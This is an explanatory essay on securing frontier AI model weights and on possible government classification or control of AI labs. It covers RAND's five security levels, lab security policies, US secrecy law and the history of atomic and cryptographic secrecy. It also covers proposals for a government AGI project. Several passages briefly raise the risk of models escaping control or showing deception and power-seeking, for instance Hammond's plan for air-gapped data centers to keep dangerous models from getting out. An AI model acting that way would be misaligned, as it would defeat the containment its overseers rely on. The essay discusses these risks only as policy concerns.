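# Government classification and control of frontier AI labs: why supporters of securing model weights disagree

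## Model weights, classified security and the degrees of state control

A handful of American companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. These frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are private businesses that run their own security. Since about 2023, people in Washington and inside the labs have argued over whether this can last. The argument starts from the risk of theft, because a finished model is a set of files and anyone who copies them has the model.

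China hawks want model weights secured mainly to keep China from gaining American AI, while safety advocates mainly want to prevent a catastrophe, whether from people who misuse a model or from a model that its makers cannot control. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on lab security, gives both kinds of reason in a Foresight Institute profile, *Lisa Thiergart* (2026). She wants to keep unsafe models away from malicious states and groups, and to contain the risk of losing control while researchers work on making AI systems behave as intended. A China hawk could accept the first aim without caring much about the second.

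Supporters of securing model weights disagree about who should protect them. Some want to bring the labs under classified government security, or to merge them into a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others fear that this would militarize AI, shut out independent reviewers and give too much power to a few officials. Safety advocates are themselves divided on the question.

### The file and the idea

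A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are learned in training and used to turn a question into an answer. One reason *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, gives for guarding weights ahead of a lab's other assets is their value to a thief. Weights are the product of all the computing power, data and know-how that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also avoids any limits and monitoring the developer imposes on its customers.

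RAND's other reason is that weights are comparatively easy to guard. The files run to terabytes, and most employees need to use the model but not to read the weights themselves, so a lab can keep its copies on a few machines and give staff limited, monitored access. None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has published.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A rival state is far more likely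 than a terrorist group to have these, so algorithmic secrets should matter most to people whose main worry is China.

Training methods are also much harder to secure than model weights. A method is recorded in code, design documents and chat messages, and everyone who worked on it knows it, so a researcher who leaves for a competitor takes that knowledge along. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is compact enough that experts at a RAND workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The same experts ranked human sources, including employees who talk too much, as the most serious threat. There were only 20 experts, and they were giving judgments rather than measurements, but it is hard to see how securing a server room could stop people from explaining an idea in conversation.

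### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* became the common technical reference for people who otherwise agree on little. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, then sorted attackers into categories by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level to match each one. The figures below come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' restatement of the scale.

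| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
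| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL3, a lab reduces the number of people with access and sets up two independent layers of defense. At SL4, it needs four layers and can no longer rely on software at the critical points, so the key safeguards must be in hardware. At SL5, it needs eight layers, keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are serving users, and matches the protection that the government requires for Top Secret material.

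RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Supporters of a larger government role have relied on that finding ever since, although needing the government's help doesn't imply that the government should be in command. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the view that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The list of SL5 measures is therefore an informed guess about what would work.

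### Where the labs stand

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies' published safety policies address protecting model weights. It is harder to establish how much protection the companies have in place. OpenAI describes hardware-backed security and a "zero-trust" design, in which systems check every request, even those from inside the company, but these terms do not show which RAND security level it meets.

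In May 2025 Anthropic brought in its ASL-3 standard, whose security measures protect weights against attackers other than states. The revision history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company narrowed the standard the same month, changing a footnote to put sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, outside its scope. RAND's SL3 covers insiders up to senior researchers, so ASL-3 fell short of it on insider threats.

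Security practices varied across the industry. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 task force said that some weights were still stored on researchers' own laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3. This is an outside estimate, and labs have good reason not to publish the details needed to check it. If it is right, the labs can keep out criminals but cannot count on keeping out a capable intelligence service.

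Safety advocates disagree over how much more labs must do to secure model weights. *The Checklist*, an essay on what a lab must get right, called for defenses against all but the most sophisticated state attacks once AI begins to transform the economy. A commenter replied that this amounts to roughly SL4 and is too little, because the essay itself predicts that the weights of such AI will be among the most sought-after assets in the world. The objection seems sound, since SL4 is by definition insufficient if a major power would make the theft a top priority.

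Anthropic will not promise even SL4 on its own. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stopped to build such defenses while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had earlier committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's argument for retreating from that commitment also supports rules that bind every lab at once, and the company itself writes that third-party governance of all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

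Timing makes this worse, because AI research may be automated before labs have secured their systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported in October that the company had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, but not the matching physical security. The prototypes were chiefly meant to show how much isolation from outside networks would reduce productivity. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It aims to complete a broad hardening of its internal systems by July 2027, yet considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the default path, AI research will probably be automated before labs reach that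 level.

The task force wants labs to prepare so that they can switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first set of requirements in May, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard now lists 43 controls and has a target date of 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange. The standard, which anyone can read, adapts the federal government's public catalogue of security controls.

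### What classified security adds

Classification is a legal status that restricts information to approved people and makes unauthorized disclosure punishable. People who say a lab needs "government-grade" security usually mean the working practices that have developed around classification.

An employee first needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes investigators checking criminal and financial records, interviewing friends and relatives, and sometimes requiring a polygraph test. The process can take months or years. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might never finish clearing many of the people a lab most wants to hire.

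Officials divide secret work into compartments and admit people with clearances only to those their jobs require, so that one disloyal employee cannot reveal all of it. The work takes place in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building with guards, walls that block eavesdropping, computers cut off from outside networks and a ban on personal electronics. Counterintelligence staff watch the people inside. Anne Neuberger, a former chief risk officer of the National Security Agency, told AI Frontiers that after Edward Snowden leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, it began to require two people to approve sensitive tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behavior.

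A company can copy much of this. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page, included several internal "clearance levels", compartments for sensitive data, approval by more than one person for access to weights, and regular sweeps for listening devices. But a company cannot issue a government clearance, use the state's investigative powers on applicants, or see for itself what intelligence agencies know about who is trying to get in.

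Strict security could drive away staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would leave for a startup if they were ordered to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, answered that SL5 never meant putting a whole lab inside a SCIF. Most staff do not need to read the full model's weights, so the extreme rules would apply to small groups.

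Nevo's answer applies to weights but not to algorithmic secrets, where the two RAND studies diverge. To protect the most sensitive methods against a top-priority state operation, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cleared staff "or an equivalent verification process", no remote work, limits on travel, living quarters on site, and a ban on working in more than one of the top compartments. They concede that the ban is especially awkward in AI research, which often advances by combining ideas from different areas. Whether a lab would need restrictions like those at wartime Los Alamos therefore depends heavily on whether the aim is to protect its weights or its researchers' knowledge.

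### Five degrees of state control

"Government control" covers arrangements that have little in common. Five degrees are worth keeping apart, from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Assistance. The government offers expertise, and the lab decides what to accept. An essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a national sprint to bring AI systems up to SL5.
2. Testing and inspection. Officials examine a model or a lab's defenses. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day look at certain models before release, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reported. A classified benchmark of hacking ability decides which models qualify. The test is secret, but the lab's research is not.
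3. Mandatory security and clearances. The law sets a standard of protection and can require vetting for sensitive jobs. Nuclear and chemical companies already work under security rules of this sort.
4. Classification of research. The methods themselves become secret, as the design of nuclear weapons has been since the 1940s. A researcher who found a better way to train a model could not publish it, or describe it to a colleague without clearance.
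5. Government direction or ownership. The state runs the work, as it ran the Manhattan Project, and as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that it would come to run AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a single American project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. She suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts, might produce something close to nationalization without a formal takeover, though lawyers dispute how far the act reaches.

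Mandatory security already exists in a mild form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company ensures adequate cybersecurity for models under the European Union's AI Act, and it also serves as the safety framework that California law requires. In another study, RAND drew lessons for AI from seven American compliance regimes, including those in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness, which are real drawbacks but do not involve secrecy.

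Most measures that protect weights require no more state control than mandatory security. RAND wrote its benchmarks as measures for labs to take. Even at SL5, it calls for protection *equivalent* to that of Top Secret material, which concerns how well a lab guards its weights and doesn't change their legal status. A lab could keep its weights in an isolated facility, with vetted staff and advice from intelligence agencies, and still publish papers and let outsiders test its models. No lab has yet shown that this works at SL5, but what labs lack is mostly buildings, hardware and trained people, which classifying the research would not provide.

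Algorithmic secrets are the hard case for this view. At the second-highest security level, which covers standard operations by leading states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already call for reviews of what employees publish and policies on what they post online. A lab that followed this advice would share much less about its work, even without classification. But the company could still choose to release a method once it was out of date or reviewers needed to see it, whereas a classified method stays secret until the government agrees to release it.

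## How the United States kept research secret before AI, 1939 to 1999

Both sides of the argument over AI labs cite the atomic bomb. China hawks recall that the government took over a field of physics, kept the work secret and had a weapon before anyone else. Opponents of classification recall that Soviet spies infiltrated the project while most of Congress was kept uninformed. The bomb is the best-known precedent, but a closer one for a private lab is probably the government's attempt in the 1970s to restrain cryptography researchers who had no access to its secrets. The government found that it had very little legal authority to restrain them.

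### The bomb and its spies

A scientist asked for secrecy before any official did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1936 he assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it from being published. When news of uranium fission spread in January 1939, he urged other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on February 2. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway in March, reporting that fission releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard's American colleagues then saw little point in withholding their results, and similar results from New York appeared in April.

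By mid-1940 American physicists had agreed among themselves to withhold papers on fission. In his history *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist calls this restraint extraordinary for academics used to sharing their results freely. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

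General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He divided the work into compartments, and for the first time such controls covered many employees of private companies and universities as well as soldiers and officials. The project treated all atomic information as "born classified". According to Quist, nobody gave much thought to the principles of classification until the war was nearly over. Robert Oppenheimer won an exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Its scientists could discuss one another's problems at a weekly colloquium, which he thought would help solve them faster. AI researchers would presumably want the same exception.

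Congress paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, but very few members knew what the money was for. The War Department briefed a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June. The rest voted for money hidden in the Army's budget. Harry Truman, who ran the Senate's investigation of war spending, agreed in 1943, at the secretary of war's request, not to investigate certain plants. He received his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president. By then Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had been reading intelligence reports on the Allied work for two years.

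Much of the later intelligence came from two physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, arrived in the United States with a British team in December 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the following August. American officials accepted Britain's word that he was reliable. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950. Theodore Hall, whom the project had hired from Harvard at 18, approached Soviet agents on his own initiative while on leave in New York in October 1944. Prosecutors never charged Hall, and the public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) released decoded Soviet cables.

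The United States tested a plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks later. Two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

Spies got through the secrecy around the atomic bomb, but historians usually credit them with saving the Soviet Union only a year or two. Most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests went into finding uranium and building reactors, which stolen documents could not supply. The bomb is therefore a poor guide to how much time a leak of model weights would leave, because a rival state could run the weights at once on chips it may already own. The bomb is a closer comparison for a stolen training method, which a rival would still have to carry out, as it would a bomb design.

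The spies also show the limits of vetting and compartments. Fuchs worked in the theoretical division on the problem that Moscow most wanted solved, and no compartment could have kept the design from him while he was helping to produce it. A clearance system can lower the odds of hiring a spy, but two governments' checks failed to keep Fuchs out.

### What a president can classify

Ordinary classification, which labels information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, is much narrower than the wartime controls. It rests on a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in December 2009. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, still treated the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an account of changes made that August.

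An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into a listed category, such as military plans or scientific matters relating to national security.
- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

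A powerful new training method might well fit a listed category and do damage if it leaked. But if a private lab developed it with its own money, the government neither owns it nor commissioned it. The order also covers information under government "control", but it defines control as an originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so officials cannot bring a lab's work under the order by declaring it important.

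President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the product of private research "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest", except where the research drew on classified information given to the developer. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes the rule. A lab can therefore bring its research into the classification system by taking a government contract for it, selling the government rights in it, or building on secrets it has received. Work that the lab does separately, on its own account, stays outside the system.

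### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Atomic energy is the main exception. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress extended the Manhattan Project's controls into peacetime and named the protected information Restricted Data. The 1954 version of the act, quoted in *Born secret*, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified.

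Information is Restricted Data because of its subject matter, regardless of who did the work or paid for it, and no official has to mark it as classified. If a physicist worked out a new bomb design at home, it would be Restricted Data as soon as the physicist wrote it down. The federal regulation that implements the act, *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, therefore applies to anyone who might generate such information, as well as to people with authorized access. Officials once classified a lecture by a visiting Soviet citizen.

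The government has seldom used this power on private work, perhaps because few people outside the government have the means to do the kind of research involved. The Federation of American Scientists stated that it had happened only once, but corrected this after one serving and one former official recalled two other cases. One involved a technology for separating isotopes with lasers, and the other was laser fusion research at a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

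The only major court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued to stop it, although in the Pentagon Papers decision of 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought this case was different because the article contained technical detail that might help another country build the weapon sooner, and because the Atomic Energy Act, unlike any law in the earlier case, expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction. He blocked publication temporarily on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

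The magazine appealed. On September 16, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter from a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government dropped its case the next day, and the article ran in November.

*United States v. Progressive* silenced the magazine for about six months and left the constitutional question open. No appeals court has decided whether information can be secret from birth when a private citizen assembles it from public sources. How the case collapsed matters at least as much for AI. Morland's work was reproducible, and an injunction against one magazine did not stop other people from working out the same thing. Several frontier labs, some of them outside the United States, are looking for better training methods at the same time. A secrecy order on the first lab to find one would keep the method secret only until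 another lab found it too.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, through patent applications. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, so patent office staff check applications against a list of sensitive technologies and send the matches to defense agencies. If an agency's head concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then cannot disclose the invention or receive the patent, and faces a $10,000 fine and two years in prison for breaking the order. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

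Inventors get little warning because the current list is itself classified, as Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. A 1971 list that has since become public included inflatable boats and solar generators. The act applies even to inventions that private people or companies made without government support, which the Federation of American Scientists calls remarkable on its *Invention Secrecy* page.

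*Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video from February 2026, gives the newest count of secrecy orders in force, 6,543 (Hansen, 2026). The patent office counted 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40.

Those totals overstate the burden on outsiders, because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The office counted 25 new orders on private inventions, which it calls "John Doe" orders, in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024. Hansen reports 18 for 2025. Orders also differ in severity. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of the mildest type, which restricts exports but lets the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business in the United States.

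The few private inventors who do receive an order have weak remedies. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and it called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. Nestor thinks that the orders may be unconstitutional restraints on speech, but doubts that inventors can get a court to hear the argument, since they may lose their standing to sue once the agency lifts the order. The government can thus avoid a ruling by lifting orders that would be hard to defend.

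Secrecy also tends to last longer than the reasons for it. In 1963 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles used in the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were also classified, and by 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap that it could not easily destroy. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975. A safety researcher waiting for permission to examine a classified training method would have reason to worry about similar delays.

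The act's largest gap is that the government can impose a secrecy order only when someone has applied for a patent. During the Second World War the Navy had a paint that kept barnacles off its ships. The Navy's patent counsel later testified that he could give anyone a barrel of it without fear that they would soon learn to make it, but that a patent application would disclose "the complete story". Similarly, an AI lab can sell access to a model, keep the training method as a trade secret and never file for a patent, leaving the government no application to put under an order.

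### The cryptographers

Until the 1970s the NSA and its counterparts abroad did nearly all serious cryptography research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, and a field of open research grew up around it within a couple of years. Like today's AI researchers, the newcomers did work that had obvious civilian uses but also worried an intelligence agency.

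In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that researchers who discussed cryptography could be breaking the export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. In 1978 the government issued two secrecy orders at the NSA's request. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler for radios by Carl Nicolai and three co-inventors. The government withdrew both orders the same year, after protests and press coverage.

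The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in print and middle managers had made the decision with nobody in a position to challenge it. He had approved Nicolai's order himself. The reviewers disagreed, and Inman held that where there was uncertainty "we should err on the side of national security". That rule is understandable for an intelligence chief, but it would make much of a young science secret, because uncertainty is normal there.

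Inman also said that he had no power to make private research secret outside patents and exports. He wanted authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gives over nuclear work, but Congress never gave it to him.

Funding gave the NSA another possible means of controlling cryptography research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, had begun sending the cryptography proposals it received to the NSA for review. In August 1980 it told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman said he would refuse the NSA's money, and wondered what would happen if the agency paid for his work and then classified it. His colleague Ronald Rivest feared that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography to include Adleman's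 research on what makes a computation hard or easy, which is a basic question of computer science.

The two sides settled on a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. The scheme let the agency see participants' papers early but gave it no way to hold back anyone else's. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. The agency was still relying on requests in 2026, when it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

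In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that they should accept voluntary review in other sensitive fields too, including computer hardware and software, or face a public backlash over technology reaching the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel studied the leakage that year and concluded that universities and open scientific exchange accounted for very little of it.

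President Reagan largely adopted the panel's view. His National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, provides that fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that where national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should use classification. The directive was meant to stop agencies from imposing vaguer restrictions on unclassified work. Academics still cite it as a charter of openness, but it would do little for a frontier lab, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and expressly distinguishes it from proprietary research. The best methods that a lab keeps from its competitors therefore fall outside the definition.

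The government could still use export law to restrict the publication of encryption research. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so anyone who posted it on the internet risked a charge of exporting arms without a license. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. The district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional.

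The panel objected in particular that officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process had no firm deadline, and applicants had no prompt route to a judge. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the case never reached a final ruling. Bernstein won in practice but set no binding precedent, much like *The Progressive* twenty years earlier.

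In the withdrawn opinion, the judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but they declined to extend that reasoning to all software. A paper describing a training method also explains an idea. A file of model weights, which no person can read, has a weaker claim to protection. The government would therefore probably find it easier to regulate a lab's weights than its ideas.

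### A training method with no government contract

Suppose a frontier lab, using its own money and no classified information, finds a way to train models with half the usual computing power. The government learns of the method and wants to keep it from China.

Executive Order 13526 does not apply, because the government has no stake in the lab's work. The government could acquire one if the lab agreed to a contract or sold it rights. It might even try to force a contract on the lab under the Defense Production Act, but it is doubtful that this would bring an existing method under the order.

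The Atomic Energy Act does not apply either, since a general training method is not data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material. But if the lab's staff tested whether the finished model could design a nuclear bomb, and it could, its answers might be Restricted Data under the act as soon as it produced them.

The Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if a lab filed for a patent, so a lab could avoid the law by not filing.

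Export law comes closest. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can control emerging technologies, and it could require a license to send the method abroad or share it with many foreign employees inside the United States. That would hurt labs that recruit as widely as these do. But the department would first have to write a rule covering the method. Even then, the lab could discuss the method freely with Americans, and the current rules generally don't cover published information. In January 2025 the department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

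The presidential order of June 2026 that set up voluntary government testing also forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements, Defense One (2026) reported. A president can revoke such an order quickly, but doing so would lift the prohibition without creating any power to classify the method.

To make the method secret against the lab's will, Congress would have to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. The statute would need to define protected information by subject, so that it covered private work, and have an agency decide what qualifies. It would also need penalties, clearances for people who already know the secret, and a way to release information that no longer needs protection. Labs would demand compensation, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. After *Bernstein*, a careful drafter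 would also include deadlines and prompt review by a judge.

Defining what to keep secret would be the hardest part. In 1946 Congress could base its definition on bombs and a few rare materials that the government already monopolized, but training methods aren't tied to a particular weapon or material. The same efficiency improvement might serve a chatbot, a drug-discovery program and a cyberweapon, and researchers in several countries may be close to finding it. A narrow definition would go out of date within months, while a broad one would put much of computer science under secrecy, as Rivest feared in 1980.

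Congress has a milder model for protecting weights. In 1980 it authorized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make nuclear plant operators protect detailed information about their guards, alarms and security plans. That information is unclassified, but operators may share it only with people who need it, and the commission can penalize leaks. A similar law could make labs guard their weights and the plans of the buildings that house them, while leaving researchers free to publish.

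## The proposals of 2023 and 2024 for a government AGI project

American law gives the government little control over company-funded AI research. In 2023 and 2024, several people went beyond asking for new rules and called for the government to run or fund the research. The best-known proposals aimed to beat China to AGI, but one of the earliest came from an economist who worried mainly that nobody understood how powerful AI might fail.

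### Hammond's government data centers

Samuel Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made his case in Politico in May 2023 and expanded it a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). In two years, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved the expected arrival of a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026, and Hammond thought ordinary rule-making was too slow for that. He proposed a joint venture between the government and the leading labs, under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. It would:

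- bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- build government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to cooperate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in those data centers;
- let academics and other outside scientists examine the inner workings of large models;
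- give the government its own computers for training models, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

The degree of state control would depend on the risk of the work, in three tiers modelled on those for biology labs. Companies could continue research that used or extended existing models without interference. To build something a little more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept testing and audits, and keep the weights private. They could do the largest training runs only inside the government's data centers, some of which would be top secret. Hammond suggested defining the tiers by computing power, and lowering the thresholds whenever someone found a more efficient way to train.

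He wanted the data centers cut off from the internet to keep dangerous models from getting out. His post does not mention China or foreign spies. He also wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models far beyond what companies could afford, including some that researchers had reason to think dangerous. Scientists could then study deception or power-seeking years before such models reached the market.

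Hammond accepted that the program might produce a superintelligence. He reasoned that if controlling one is as hard as the pessimists believe, either everyone will die anyway or the project will find solid evidence for shutting the research down. This omits a third case, in which the project builds the dangerous system sooner than companies would have, losing years in which safety research might have succeeded. The budget is also out of date. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to be training models on $100 billion computing clusters by 2027 or 2028, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of them would have to spend on that scale or take over their machines.

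Hammond's plan is a counterexample to the idea that state facilities must exclude outsiders, since he wanted more scientists to examine the internals of large models than the companies allowed. The exception would be the most dangerous models, which would be kept in top-secret buildings where an academic would presumably need a clearance.

### Aschenbrenner's route from superintelligence to state control

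The idea of a government AGI project became famous in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan from the consultancy Gladstone AI, credits him with taking the idea from Silicon Valley conversation into the mainstream. His chapter on the government's role, *IV. The Project*, starts from a claim about weapons and ends with the state in charge. Some of the steps in between support only better security for the labs, so a reader can accept them without accepting state control.

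Aschenbrenner begins with military power. He expects AGI around 2027, after which AI systems would automate AI research, make a decade's progress in a year and produce superintelligence by 2030. He thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months could decide a war. An enemy might use superhuman hacking, or swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. If he is right, either a thief or a reckless owner could do enormous harm with a superintelligence. Security and command would therefore both matter more, but his argument doesn't establish who should provide them.

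The next premise is that no company can withstand a determined state's spies. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner complains that labs compare their security with that of other start-ups and can barely keep out amateur hackers. He concludes that a private company probably could not protect its weights if China's Ministry of State Security made stealing them its top priority. RAND's finding about its highest security level was similar.

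Aschenbrenner's urgency, however, comes from the risk that algorithmic secrets will be stolen. He argues that the theft of GPT-4 would hardly matter by the time AGI arrived, but that the methods labs were developing in 2024 might help China build its own AGI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because such a theft might never become public.

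He then argues that only the government can supply what the labs lack: extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF, limits on researchers' freedom to quit, and physical defense of the data centers. He is largely right that labs would need the government's help with this, but wrong to conclude that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". Officials already vet staff and inspect secure buildings at Lockheed Martin, a defense contractor that still has private shareholders and chooses its own chief executive. A lab could accept the same arrangement and still decide which models to train and release.

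Aschenbrenner's best answer may be a remark on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which *Control Plane* quotes. He said that intelligence agencies would "at the very least" need to run security for the labs, and would already be "controlling access to everything". An agency that can take away a chief scientist's clearance has power over the lab, whatever the contract provides. But this is a better reason to limit the agency's powers in writing and let staff appeal its decisions than to hand over the rest of the company.

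The case for government command rests mostly on a separate worry, about private power. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government without the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He also distrusts the special boards that labs set up to restrain their executives, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. He has more faith in a democratic government because it has courts, a constitution and generals who can refuse illegal orders, and these have held up for a very long time.

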